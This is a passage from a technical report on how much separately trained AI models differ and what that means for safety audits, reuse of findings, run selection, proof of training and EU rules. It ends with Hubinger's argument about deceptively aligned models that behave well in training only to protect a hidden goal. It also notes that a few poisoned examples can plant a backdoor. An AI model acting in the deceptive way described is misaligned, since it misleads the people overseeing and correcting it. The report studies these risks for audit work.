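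| 4 | 1 | 1.7 | 3,110 |

With one pretraining run, the error can't fall below 2.7 points however often the developer repeats the safety training. Once there are several runs, a few repeats of each are good value. If a pretraining run costs $C_a$ and a post-training with its test costs $C_b$, the cheapest way to reach a given precision is to post-train each run about

$$m = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2\,C_a}{\sigma_a^2\,C_b}}$$

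times, which is between three and four here. If post-training cost as much as pretraining, the formula would give less than one, so the developer should post-train each run once and spend the rest on more runs.

The same figures explain why 23.4% of comparisons based on one model each put two data recipes in the wrong order. If the recipe averages, with their standard deviation of 3.5 points, and the errors of single models both follow bell curves, the chance of a wrong order is

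$$\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\frac{\text{standard error}}{3.5}$$

or 25% for one model per recipe, close to the measured figure. By this formula, it would fall to 16% with three pretraining runs per recipe and 10% with ten.

Some properties vary more between runs, so measuring them takes many more runs. In *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained ten copies of a classifier for photographs of celebrities, using data with few positive examples of men. They measured the share of positive examples that each copy missed. The standard deviation of that share between copies was 4.6 times as large for men as for everyone. Since the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, estimating the average share for men equally precisely would take about 21 times as many runs.

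### How many runs are enough

An average also says little about a flaw that appears in only some runs. Suppose a share $p$ of a recipe's runs have the flaw and the auditor's test always detects it. The chance that $k$ independent runs are all clean is $(1-p)^k$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest share that $k$ clean runs can't rule out at the usual 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/k}$$

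If three runs test clean, up to 63% of the recipe's runs could still be flawed. Ten clean runs lower that bound to 26%, and 59 lower it to 5%. If the test detects the flaw only half the time, each bound doubles (capped at 100%), so even after 59 clean runs, up to about 10% could be flawed.

An auditor who picked three of the ten largest PolyPythias models at random would have missed both failed runs 47% of the time.

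A developer may also want to clear the next run of a recipe without testing it. If $k$ earlier runs have an average failure rate with a standard deviation of $s$ between them, the next run should stay below a limit 95% of the time if that average is below the limit by at least

$$t_{k-1}\; s\,\sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{k}}$$

The factor $t_{k-1}$ comes from Student's t distribution and allows for the fact that $s$ is itself an estimate. With few runs, that estimate is poor. This table gives the three quantities, assuming for the middle two columns that runs follow a bell curve:

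| Runs tested | True standard deviation, as a multiple of $s$ (95% interval) | Margin for clearing the next run | Largest share of flawed runs if all are clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unknown | unknown | 95% |
| 2 | 0.45 to 32 | 7.7 $s$ | 78% |
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 | 3.4 $s$ | 63% |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 | 2.3 $s$ | 45% |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 | 1.9 $s$ | 26% |
| 59 | 0.85 to 1.2 | 1.7 $s$ | 5% |

Three runs are useful for comparing average rates but give only a rough idea of the spread, while five to ten give a usable estimate of it. No developer will pretrain a frontier model 59 times, so clean runs alone can't support a claim that its recipe rarely produces a flawed run. The practical solution is to test every checkpoint before release.

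A developer with many small experiments can estimate the spread with fewer runs of each by pooling them. For their 150-million-parameter models, Chang and colleagues combined the differences between runs of the same recipe across 25 recipes, with three runs each. If all the recipes vary equally, this estimates the spread as precisely as 51 runs of one recipe would. They used the pooled estimate to check a new run from an unused seed. Its average loss on held-out text was only 0.05 standard deviations from the average of the earlier runs, after adjusting the standard deviation for the small number of earlier runs.

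Extra runs can also be useful after the audit. In *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) used several equally accurate models to decide which predictions a human expert should check. This left far fewer wrong predictions unchecked than using a single model did, and sent only moderately more cases to the expert. The experiments covered classification tasks, so they don't show whether the method would work for refusals.

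### When only one large run exists

Developers usually pretrain a frontier model only once, with no prospect of a second run. An auditor can still learn something about run-to-run variance from repeated post-training, forks of the pretraining run, or smaller models trained with the same recipe.

Repeating the post-training takes the least compute of these, but it measures only $b$, so in the jailbreak experiment it would have missed most of the disagreement between separate runs. It would also have made comparisons between attacks seem more reliable than they were. When one attack template beat another by more than 20 points on one model, new safety training reversed the order only 0.05% of the time, but a new pretraining run reversed it 8.9% of the time.

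A fork starts from a checkpoint saved partway through pretraining and continues with a different data order. Forking after 90% of training takes only a tenth of the compute of a full run. But both branches keep whatever the first 90% determined, so they probably differ less than separate runs would. Forking earlier captures more of the variation between runs but saves less compute. In Summers and Dinneen's image classifiers, a fork after the first tenth of training captured nearly all of that variation, but a fork that early still takes 90% of the compute of a full run.

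An auditor should put each fork through all of post-training before comparing refusals. Chang and colleagues report that the forks in Lu and colleagues' experiment refused alike after supervised fine-tuning and differed only after the rest of post-training.

Forks are therefore most useful as a one-sided test. If two late forks differ too much for an audit of one to cover the other, separate runs almost certainly do too, but separate runs may still differ even if the forks agree. Forks also shouldn't count as independent runs in the bound on rare flaws, since they share any flaw that arose before they separated.

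A small model can be pretrained independently many times, but its runs may not vary in the same way as the large model's. In the jailbreak experiment, results from the two smaller sizes would have predicted the effect of a new pretraining run at one billion parameters fairly well. Smaller models would not have predicted the failed runs in PolyPythias, which occurred only at the largest size. Small models also can't show how much runs vary in an ability that only large models have, such as carrying out a long cyberattack.

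These methods estimate different quantities, so an auditor who uses them should report each result separately and name the source of variation it leaves out.

### Choosing which run to show

When runs differ, a developer who has several can choose which one the auditor sees. Researchers call the underlying situation model multiplicity. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, define it for two models $h_1$ and $h_2$ that perform alike on every measure used to select them but differ on some other property. In simplified form, with performance measures $P_i$, another property $M$ and chosen tolerances $\epsilon$:

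$$|P_i(h_1) - P_i(h_2)| \le \epsilon_i \ \text{ for every } i, \qquad |M(h_1) - M(h_2)| > \epsilon_M$$

They call the random seed an arbitrary choice because developers can learn its effect only by training and evaluating the models.

In the jailbreak experiment, running safety training twenty times on one pretrained model would have cost less than a second pretraining run. A developer could do this and present only the model with the lowest failure rate. The best of twenty draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations better than the mean. With a standard deviation of 2.1 points, that model's failure rate would be about 4 points below the average for that pretraining run.

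Releasing the model that tested best may be good for users, because its failure rate may really be lower. But its result is misleading if someone uses it to describe the training recipe or to clear another model. Some of its advantage can be luck. If measurement noise is as large as the real differences between models, on average half of the best model's apparent lead will disappear in a new test. A developer who knows the auditor's prompts can also choose the run that happens to do well on them.

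In *Adversarial Multiplicity*, Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) found that people with a stake in a model's output can often find an equally accurate model that favours them. An auditor who inspects the chosen model won't detect this selection, even with all its code and data, because retraining it would give the same result. Chou and colleagues conclude that the auditor also needs to know the plan the developer committed to before the search began.

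Researchers who run drug trials already have to register their statistical analysis in advance. Chou and colleagues reviewed 54 laws, regulations, guidance documents and standards, along with 11 court rulings, in areas from credit scoring to forensic DNA analysis. They found no registration requirement in any of these areas, though some researchers register their studies voluntarily.

For a language model, registration could work as follows:

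1. Before training, the developer gives an outside party a description of the recipe, the number of runs planned, the rule for choosing among them and the rule for abandoning a run. The developer also deposits a hash of the code and data. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and any change to the file changes it.
2. The outside party draws the seeds, so the developer can't search for a favourable one beforehand.
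3. The developer logs every run, including failed ones, with its seed, computing time and test results.
4. The developer submits the hash of the chosen checkpoint before seeing the auditor's prompts.
5. The auditor tests the checkpoint with that hash and reports how many runs the developer chose from.

This arrangement depends on a complete log. An auditor could compare the computing time in the log with the data centre's own records. A missing pretraining run would leave a large gap, but a missing post-training run might be hard to notice. The accounts Chang and colleagues published for their own study show how detailed such records can be. They cover all 11,397 GPU-hours, including 362 spent on jobs that didn't finish.

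Registration suits pretraining better than post-training, because developers plan a pretraining run long in advance but often change post-training as problems appear. Chou and colleagues acknowledge that developers of constantly updated products can't always foresee their objectives, and recommend keeping dated versions of deployed models so that people can settle a dispute about an output using the version that produced it. For post-training, a complete log and dated checkpoints are probably more realistic than a fixed plan.

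### Proof of training

A hash shows that the auditor and the users have the same checkpoint, but not how the developer made that checkpoint. Proof of training is evidence that a checkpoint came from the declared data and code. In one approach, the developer saves checkpoints throughout training, and a verifier repeats some of the steps between them and checks that the results are close to the saved checkpoints.

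The verifier has to accept small differences caused by hardware rounding, but it is hard to decide how large a difference to allow. Chang and colleagues repeated the pretraining of a 150-million-parameter model with its original seed. They had set a limit beforehand that its perplexity should be within 1% of the original's on each of eleven sets of text, but the largest difference was 4.7%. They then trained the model partway a second time. At successive checkpoints, the largest difference between their own two runs was between 2.6% and 15.6%. The 1% limit would therefore have rejected an honest repetition, but a much looser limit might accept a model trained on slightly different data.

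In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out that a few training examples can be enough to add a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. They argue that approximate checks could miss such a small change to the data, and that verifiers need to be able to reproduce training bit for bit.

Ordinary deterministic training doesn't guarantee the same result on different types of machine. So Donaghy and colleagues made theirs reproducible across different processors, to let anyone check it on an ordinary computer. Their software adds numbers in the same order and uses the same rounding rules on every machine. It calculates each random number from the seed and a position in the sequence, so the result doesn't depend on how many processors share the work. It also keeps the training text in the same order, however many machines the developer uses.

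They used this software to pretrain a 1.6-billion-parameter language model, and released its data, code and regular checkpoints. An auditor can repeat a single training step and compare the result with the published one. Since repeating the whole run on one computer would take too long, they propose dividing the steps among many auditors.

Checking a random sample of steps catches widespread tampering more reliably than a single altered step. If auditors check 10% of the steps, they have a 99.5% chance of catching a developer who altered 50 steps, but only a 10% chance of catching one who altered a single step. To rule out a change to one step, they have to check every step. Even that shows only that the model came from the published data, which could itself contain a backdoor.

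### What exact replay costs

Switching off hardware randomness used to slow training a lot in some cases. Zhuang and colleagues reported an overhead of "up to 746%", meaning that deterministic training took 746% of the normal GPU time (about seven and a half times as much), not 746% more. That figure came from a small test network with unusually large filters on a GPU design from 2016. On two newer GPUs, the same network took 241% and 196% of the normal time. The ten standard image networks they tested took between 101% and 211% of the normal time across all three GPUs.

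Most of the more recent figures are for running a finished model. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) gives an overhead of about 34% for SGLang, a program for serving language models, and reports that SGLang's developers have extended the method to fully reproducible reinforcement learning. *EigenAI* (2026) reports an overhead of 1.8% on one type of GPU, although the outputs didn't match those from an older type. These figures don't measure the overhead of exact reproducibility in a frontier pretraining run, which uses thousands of processors at once.

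An auditor who wants others to be able to repeat a test exactly should record the test conditions along with the checkpoint's hash. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found identical outputs with the same GPU model, software versions, number format for the weights and number of GPUs sharing each layer's calculations.

### Why exact replay is not convergence

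Replaying a run exactly produces the same checkpoint, with the same $a_i$ and $b_{ij}$, so ten exact replays count as one run in every formula above. They can confirm where the checkpoint came from, but they don't show what another seed would have produced. An ordinary rerun from the same seed counts as another run, because differences in hardware rounding make it diverge from the original.

Deterministic training doesn't make runs with different seeds agree. When Zhuang and colleagues removed all hardware randomness but varied the seeds, pairs of image classifiers still disagreed on 14.9% of the images.

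Determinism also doesn't let a developer isolate the effect of a small change to the recipe. If the developer removes one document and repeats the training deterministically, the calculations change slightly at the point where the document used to be. Later steps can amplify that change until the two models differ as much as models from separate runs, as happened in Summers and Dinneen's experiment with a single altered bit. To measure the document's own effect, the developer would have to train with several seeds with the document and several without it, then compare the averages.

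Exact replay also can't show that a developer trained only one model. A developer could train twenty models deterministically, publish the best and give auditors everything they need to reproduce it. Auditors therefore need a registered plan and a complete log of runs as well as proof of training.

### Relying on the assessment of a similar model

Under the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a developer who classes a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model can skip the independent external evaluation and doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access to the model after release. The Code's safety chapter covers only the most advanced models. In a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafters said they had assumed these obligations would apply to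 about 5 to 15 companies.

To serve as a reference, a model must normally have passed the Code's full risk assessment. A model that was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 can qualify without that assessment if there are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The developer must also know enough about the reference model's characteristics, but the Code assumes this for any model the developer made itself.

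The rule is useful for developers who release several related models at once. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of training Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models together, demonstrating that Opus is safe, and applying similar safeguards to Sonnet. Those models differ in more than their random seeds, so the rule would apply even more easily to a second run of the same training recipe.

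The Code's safety margin should allow for variance between runs, which can require a wide margin. Suppose a developer has tested three runs, and their failure rates have a standard deviation of 3.44 points, as in the jailbreak experiment. By the table above, their average failure rate would have to be about 12 points below the acceptable limit before the developer could clear a fourth run without testing it. With ten tested runs and the same standard deviation, a margin of about 7 points would be enough. With only one tested run, the developer couldn't estimate the standard deviation and would have to use an estimate from other models.

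Under the Code, developers also need not repeat parts of a model's earlier assessments that are "still appropriate". When a developer repeats post-training, an old refusal test may no longer be appropriate if its result was close to the limit.

A reference model can lose its status, for example because new evidence shows that its risks are unacceptable. The developer then has six months to find another suitable reference or complete the assessments it skipped. To know which models this affects, the developer needs a record of every model it cleared by comparison, with the hash of the reference checkpoint, the number of runs used in the comparison and the safety margin.

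## Making runs agree, and the cost in capability

If training runs of the same recipe varied less, a developer could reuse more of each audit and approve new models with a smaller safety margin. Researchers have tested several ways to reduce this variation, mostly on image classifiers and on models that predict whether people will click on advertisements. Runs often became both more alike and more accurate, so making runs agree doesn't have to make models less capable. But it usually takes extra compute, which the developer could have used to train a more capable model.

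No published experiment has measured how much capability a frontier model would lose if its training runs were made to agree. Even for small language models, the evidence on refusals covers only runs that share their starting weights, their data order or a checkpoint.

### Why agreement and accuracy can rise together

Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, start from an identity that links disagreement to accuracy. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be two models that each predict a number, $\bar f$ the average of their predictions, and $D$ the average squared difference between them. If MSE is the mean squared error, then

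$$\mathrm{MSE}(\bar f) = \frac{\mathrm{MSE}(f_1)+\mathrm{MSE}(f_2)}{2} - \frac{D}{4}$$

Suppose the right answer is 1 and two models predict 0.6 and 0.8. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. The average prediction, 0.7, has a squared error of 0.09. The improvement of 0.01 is a quarter of the squared difference between their predictions.

When two equally good models disagree, the average of their predictions is better than either. Moving every run towards that average therefore improves both agreement and accuracy, but making runs agree on something else, such as the answers of one older model, can lower accuracy.

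### Starting from shared weights

The easiest way to make runs agree is to pretrain once and start every later run from that checkpoint. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, models that shared a pretraining run failed on nearly the same jailbreaks. A probe built for one such model also often works on another without a rotation to align their representations.

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) tested when a small change to one copy of a network leads it to a different solution. They switched off all randomness, slightly changed one copy at a chosen step and trained both copies to the end. Early in training, changing a single weight was enough to put a loss barrier between the finished copies, but the same change didn't do this later. Making the network wider or shallower, or raising the learning rate more slowly at the start, made training more stable, but even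 combining these settings didn't remove the early instability. Pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than untrained ones. In some language models, however, more pretraining made fine-tuning less stable, so starting the copies from a later checkpoint isn't always better.

Branching saves compute, but the developer has to keep everything the shared pretraining has already determined. *On the Factory Floor* (2022), an account of Google's system for predicting ad clicks, warns that starting from previously trained weights can lock a model into a bad solution. The developer also gives up any capability it would have gained by pretraining again with newer data or a better architecture. If it only wanted to repeat the safety training, it gives up no capability.

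Sharing only the random starting weights helps less. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, sharing them reduced disagreement between image classifiers from 8.0% to 5.7% of test images without changing accuracy, while sharing only the data order made almost no difference. Chang and colleagues detected no effect on jailbreaks from sharing either one in their experiment.

A developer can also make training runs share some layers. For *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann copied the input and output layers of the toy bracket-checking transformer into four new models and kept those layers fixed while the rest trained. The largest mismatch between the models' weights, measured as a squared error after alignment, fell from about 7.5 to 0.5. That is still 500 times McCann's threshold for treating weights as the same, and the activations between the shared layers still differed by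 a rotation. Some steering vectors worked on the other models without being rotated, because the shared output weights fixed their directions. Others worked only partly or had the opposite effect.

This experiment can't reveal much about capability, because the task was easy enough for models to reach 99.99% accuracy. In a full-sized language model, freezing these layers would force every later run to use the first model's vocabulary and its vector for each token.

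### Averaging weights

Another method is to fine-tune a model several times and average the weights to make a "model soup". *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) tested this with four fine-tunings of a model that makes decisions. Two of them disagreed on 9.5% of test decisions. A soup of two differed from each of its members on 5.2%, and a soup of all four on 6.5%. Accuracy rose from 92.1% to 92.5% for soups of two, but the 95% interval for the gain runs from −0.2 to +0.9 points. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) averaged four fine-tunings of a model that ranks search results, and again the gain was close to the variation between runs.

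These figures compare each averaged model with the runs that went into it, but an auditor needs to know how closely two averaged models agree when they are made from separate sets of runs. If averaging weights worked like averaging independent predictions, the mean squared difference between two averages of $k$ runs would be $1/k$ of that between two single runs, so averaging four fine-tunings would cut it to a quarter.

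Weight averaging fails when a loss barrier separates the runs. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that averages of independently pretrained language models scored close to chance on benchmarks, but averages of models that had continued pretraining did slightly better than ensembles. It is therefore useful mainly after fine-tuning, when runs already tend to agree more.

### Ensembles and copies trained to agree

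An ensemble keeps several models and averages their predictions instead of their weights, so it works even across a loss barrier. Eaton and colleagues proved how closely two such systems must agree when each combines $k$ models by linear regression. If $\bar R_k$ is the expected error with $k$ models, then on average

$$D \le 4\,(\bar R_k - \bar R_{2k})$$

If doubling an ensemble from four models to eight would reduce the mean squared error by only 0.001, two separately built ensembles of four differ by at most 0.004 in mean squared terms, or about 0.06 in a typical prediction. A developer can keep doubling the ensemble until another doubling would improve accuracy only slightly.

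Running an ensemble of $k$ models takes about $k$ times the compute of running one. *On the Factory Floor* reports that in Google's ad system, ensembles of three reduced the difference between two separately trained systems' predictions from 17% to 12% of the average prediction. Training the members to differ from one another, so that they cover more of the problem together, reduced it to 10% with no loss of accuracy. But ensembles were less accurate than a single network that used the same compute.

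Distillation avoids the running cost by training a single model to imitate the ensemble. Co-distillation goes further and skips the separate ensemble. It trains two copies at once, adds a penalty when their predictions differ, and keeps one of them. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the copies' predicted probabilities, the version in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* minimises

$$L(w_1) + L(w_2) + \beta\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_1\,\|\,p_2) + \mathrm{KL}(p_2\,\|\,p_1)\big]$$

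where $L$ is the ordinary loss, $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the copies' weights, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is averaged over the training examples. These are the results on five image datasets, with accuracy first and disagreement between runs second, both in percent:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Distilling two models (3× training cost) | Co-distillation (2× training cost) |
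|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.0 / 5.7 | 94.6 / 4.5 | 94.6 / 4.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.3 / 26.8 | 76.3 / 18.9 | 76.6 / 17.7 |
| ImageNet | 76.0 / 15.2 | 75.8 / 12.9 | 76.7 / 11.5 |
| iNaturalist | 61.0 / 27.0 | 61.1 / 25.3 | 61.6 / 21.7 |
| SVHN | 87.2 / 14.3 | 88.8 / 9.8 | 89.6 / 8.5 |

Co-distillation reduced both errors and disagreement on every dataset. The disagreement is between models from separate co-distilled pairs, so it shows how alike new runs would be. More accurate models have fewer chances to disagree, but that explains only part of the drop in disagreement, since on CIFAR-100 errors fell by 12% and disagreement by 34%.

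A variant that penalises uncertain predictions instead takes less compute because it needs only one model. On CIFAR-100 it barely reduced disagreement, from 26.8% to 26.6%, and it made the models overconfident. Their calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, rose from 15.2 to 17.4 percentage points. Co-distillation reduced the error to 11.4.

The table doesn't show how well ordinary training would have done with two or three times the compute. A developer with that budget could have trained a larger network, which might have been more accurate than the co-distilled one. The capability given up for agreement is the difference between those two models, so agreement could reduce capability even where the table shows a gain.

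### Smoother activation functions

The activation function ReLU has a slope of 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. Shamir, Lin and Coviello (2020), in *Smooth activations and reproducibility in deep networks*, argue that this sudden jump divides the possible weights into many regions, each with its own solution, and that chance events early in training determine which region a run enters. They proposed a replacement called SmeLU, whose slope rises gradually over a range of width $2\beta$:

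$$\mathrm{SmeLU}(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & x \le -\beta \\[2pt] \dfrac{(x+\beta)^2}{4\beta} & -\beta \le x \le \beta \\[4pt] x & x \ge \beta \end{cases}$$

They trained 40 models with each setting on a public dataset of ad clicks. With ReLU, the average AUROC was 0.781 and the relative difference between models' predictions was 36.3%. With SmeLU at $\beta = 2.5$, the AUROC was 0.787 and the difference was 22.5%. The standard deviation of AUROC between runs fell from 0.0144 to 0.0012. Some ReLU runs had probably failed, so part of the improvement may come from avoiding such failures rather than making successful runs more alike.

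Smoothness alone isn't enough. Swish, another smooth function, did worse than ReLU on both measures here, although it was competitive with SmeLU on a much larger private dataset. Too wide a transition brings the network closer to a linear model, which is more repeatable but less accurate.

Google's ad system is the clearest case of a developer getting more agreement between runs without losing capability. SmeLU brought the difference between runs' predictions below 10% with a single network and raised accuracy by 0.1%. Doubling the number of hidden layers raised accuracy by a similar amount, 0.13%, but increased training cost by 36%.

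Switching to smooth activation functions would do little for language models, because most already use them. The Pythia models use one called GELU, yet the PolyPythias runs still gave different answers to many individual questions.

### Penalising fluctuation

Ahmed, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to be Reproducible*, added two penalties to the usual classification loss $C$:

$$L = C + \lambda_s\,|C - C_{\text{prev}}| + \lambda_v V$$

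Here $C_{\text{prev}}$ is the loss in the previous pass through the data, and $V$ measures how much the model's scores vary among images of the same class. The coefficients $\lambda_s$ and $\lambda_v$ set the strength of each penalty. The first penalty multiplies the ordinary correction to the model's weights by $1-\lambda_s$ when the loss is below its previous value and by $1+\lambda_s$ when it is above. The penalty therefore slows learning while the loss is falling and strengthens the correction when the loss rises.

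With twenty seeds per setting, the standard deviation of accuracy fell in all six main image experiments. For the network ShuffleNet on CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.30 to 0.07 percentage points, while mean accuracy went from 67.9% to 67.8%. The largest loss of accuracy was half a percentage point. But with this many runs, one standard deviation has to be about 1.6 times the other before the difference is unlikely to be chance, and only two of the six results clearly exceed that ratio.

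One of those two is also doubtful, because the main analysis for ResNet-14 on CIFAR-10 gives a reduction of 42%, but a second analysis using random groups of 15 runs gives only 9%. With the larger ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100, the penalties increased the spread from 0.21 to 0.25 points.

Even a reliable reduction would be of little use to an auditor, because it concerns average accuracy, which can match while individual answers differ.

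### Correcting predictions after training

Researchers can also edit models' predictions without changing the models themselves. In *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) took 25 good models for tasks such as predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000. Their method repeatedly picks two models that disagree strongly and uses labelled examples to find which is worse where they disagree. It then shifts the worse model's predictions towards the right answers and the group's average, and keeps the change only if the error falls.

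Across four datasets, the share of cases on which two models' probabilities differed by more than 0.05 fell by 90.5% to 99.8%. Accuracy ranged from 0.7% lower to 2.6% higher than with averaging all the models' predictions.

This method makes only the models' outputs agree. It doesn't change their weights or activations, so it doesn't help an auditor transfer a probe from one model to another. It also needs labelled answers and access to every model, so it can't make a future run agree with earlier ones, and it would need substantial changes to work on open-ended text.

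### Whether larger models agree anyway

If larger models converged on their own, developers could get agreement without paying for it. Eaton and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect this. Two networks with $n$ units each can sit side by side in one network with $2n$ units, which can output the average of their predictions. Let $R_n$ be the lowest error any network of size $n$ can reach. If both models come within $\varepsilon$ of it, then

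$$D \le 4\,(R_n - R_{2n} + \varepsilon)$$

The models must agree closely if they are nearly as good as their size allows and doubling that size would barely help. In practice, the error above some floor tends to shrink in proportion to $n^{-\gamma}$, and so does the gap $R_n - R_{2n}$. Eaton and colleagues give typical values of $\gamma$ between 0.05 and 0.5 for large networks. Halving the gap takes a network four times as large if $\gamma$ is 0.5, and about a million times as large if it is 0.05.

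The theorem also assumes that training finds nearly the best possible network. If $\varepsilon$ stays the same as models grow, the bound can't fall below a limit set by $\varepsilon$. $D$ is an average over ordinary data, so if one prompt in 10,000 is a jailbreak and predictions lie between 0 and 1, complete disagreement about jailbreaks adds only 0.0001 to $D$.

Experiments haven't settled the question for large models. Fehlauer and colleagues saw reconvergence increase with size, but their largest model had only 410 million parameters. Ito and colleagues could average very wide networks without matching units, but they trained those networks on simple image datasets, and at 32 times the normal width the networks had about a thousand times as many weights. McCann's rotation results stop at a 70-million-parameter model, and the paper leaves open whether they hold above ten billion parameters.

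More training data doesn't reliably make runs agree either. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) fine-tuned speech models and measured how much the performance gaps between groups of speakers varied with the seed. That variation grew by a factor of 1.37 when the data increased from 100 to 460 hours. At 960 hours, the seed no longer mattered more than how strongly the researchers compressed the model in most comparisons. At 460 hours, training for three passes through the data increased the variation by a factor of 1.2, although the word error rate stayed the same.

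### When agreement is worth paying for

Suppose a developer fully audits one run and then trains $N$ more. A full audit costs $A$ and a training run costs $B$. After rotating tools from the first run to a new one, the auditor can reuse a share $s_r$ of the audit work. If the developer also trains the runs to agree, that share rises to $s_c$. Let $x$ be the net cost of making the runs agree, as a share of each run's training cost. It includes the cost of extra compute and of recovering any lost capability, minus the value of any capability gained.

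Training for agreement then saves $N A\,(s_c - s_r)$ and costs $(N+1)\,xB$. The two are equal when

$$x = \frac{N}{N+1}\cdot\frac{A}{B}\cdot(s_c - s_r)$$

and the method pays for itself only if its cost is below this value.

Small losses of capability can make $x$ large. Under the power law above, if the reducible part of the error rises by 1%, the network must be about 2% larger to make up for it when $\gamma$ is 0.5, and about 22% larger when $\gamma$ is 0.05. In Google's ad system, doubling the hidden layers to recover a 0.13% loss of accuracy would raise the cost of training by 36%.

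The following example uses invented figures. A full audit costs $1 million, a training run costs $20 million, and the developer trains five more runs after the first. Rotated tools let the auditor reuse 50% of the work, and training for agreement raises this to 80%. Fitting and checking the tools costs $50,000 per run in both cases.

| Option | Cost of auditing the five further runs | Cost of agreement |
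|---|---|---|
| Audit each run again | $5.00 million | none |
| Rotate the tools | $2.75 million | none |
| Train the runs to agree | $1.25 million | $1.2 million for each 1% of training cost |

Compared with rotating the tools, training for agreement saves $1.5 million, so it is worthwhile only if it costs less than 1.25% of the training budget. Changing one input at a time shows which of them matter:

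| Change to the example | Highest cost of agreement worth paying |
|---|---|
| None | 1.25% |
| Ten further runs instead of five | 1.4% |
| An audit costs $10 million | 12.5% |
| Agreement raises reuse to only 60% | 0.4% |
| Rotation doesn't work, so the alternative is to audit again | 3.1% |

The number of runs hardly matters, because each new run adds both a saving and a loss. The result depends mainly on the cost of agreement relative to the cost of an audit. Since $N/(N+1)$ and $s_c - s_r$ are both below 1, audit savings can't justify giving up more of each run's training budget than one audit costs. If an audit costs 5% as much as training, for example, the savings can't justify a method that uses 6% of the training budget.

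Co-distillation roughly doubles the training compute, so audit savings alone would almost never justify it; the extra accuracy must be worth most of the added compute. A change like SmeLU, which improved accuracy in Google's system with little extra compute, is worth making even if it saves no audit work. Branching from a shared checkpoint takes even less compute, because the developer pretrains only once.

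The calculation assumes that every reused finding is correct. If a wrong finding leads a developer to release a dangerous model, the damage could far exceed the cost of another audit, so the developer should count only findings that someone has rechecked on the new run. The calculation also leaves out time, which could strengthen the case for making runs agree if repeated audits would delay a release.

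We can't yet apply the formula to a frontier model, because nobody has measured how much more of an audit carries over between runs when language models are trained to agree, or how much capability they would lose at frontier scale. A developer could get a first estimate by training several small models with and without one of these methods, auditing all of them and counting how many findings hold across runs. Both groups would need the same total compute for a fair comparison of capability.

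## What agreement between runs can hide

Suppose a developer trains ten models with the same recipe, and all ten refuse the same requests, miss the same questions and respond to the same probes. An auditor could reuse nearly every finding about one model on the other nine. But the agreement wouldn't be evidence that any of them is safe. If the ten models fail on an average of 40% of jailbreaks, removing the variation between them leaves each one failing on 40%.

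When models agree, an attack that works on one will work on all of them, and none can catch another's mistakes. If they agree because they share a starting point, one may also pass hidden traits to another through training data that looks harmless.

### Path dependence

Training is path dependent to the extent that the finished model depends on the details and order of training. When path dependence is high, small differences early in training lead to models that behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. Low path dependence means that training reaches much the same solution despite such differences, so two companies with similar training recipes should get similar models even if they implement the details differently.

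Low path dependence can make checks during training less reliable. A half-trained model is less capable than the finished one and probably easier to understand, so a developer might want to look for shortcuts or bad goals at that stage. If early structures persist, what the developer finds will probably hold for the finished model. But suppose half the runs rely on one shortcut at the midpoint and half on another, and then a more general mechanism develops late in training and replaces both. The finished models would all agree, but the midpoint checks would describe shortcuts those models no longer use.

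Agreement between runs and continuity within a run can both be high, or both be mediocre, as they were in the answers of the PolyPythias models.

### Two routes to a deceptive model

Whether training is path dependent matters most for flaws that no behavioural test can reveal. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) considers deceptively aligned models, which have a goal of their own and behave well in training only so that training won't change that goal. During training, such a model acts just like one that shares its developers' goals. Which of the two the developers get therefore depends on the inductive biases of training, which are its tendencies to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

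The argument's premise is that the training tasks are so hard and varied that any successful model has to understand what its developers want. Three kinds of model could then succeed. An internally aligned model has the developers' goal built in. A corrigibly aligned model's goal is to find out what the developers want and do it. A deceptively aligned model understands what they want but has a different long-term goal.

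If path dependence is high, the outcome depends on how long the route to each kind of model is and how much each step improves performance. All the routes start from a model with proxies, which are rough goals that usually go along with the real one. In one experiment, an agent learned to run to the right-hand side of a video game because the coin it was supposed to collect was always there. From that point, Hubinger compares three routes:

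1. To produce an internally aligned model, training has to perfect the proxies before the model learns how its own training works. Hubinger thinks this unlikely. Each improvement to the proxies brings a smaller gain than the last, so training will improve the model's knowledge of the world at the same time.
2. To produce a corrigibly aligned model, training replaces the proxies with a pointer to the model's own understanding of what the developers want. The pointer has to be exactly right. A duckling that follows the first thing it sees will usually follow its mother, but not if a person hatched it, and training has to correct every error of this kind.
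3. To produce a deceptively aligned model, training only has to make the existing proxies long-term. A model that wants coins for ever, and knows that training will change it if it performs badly, has a reason to do exactly what the developers want for now. Its performance immediately becomes as good as its understanding allows.

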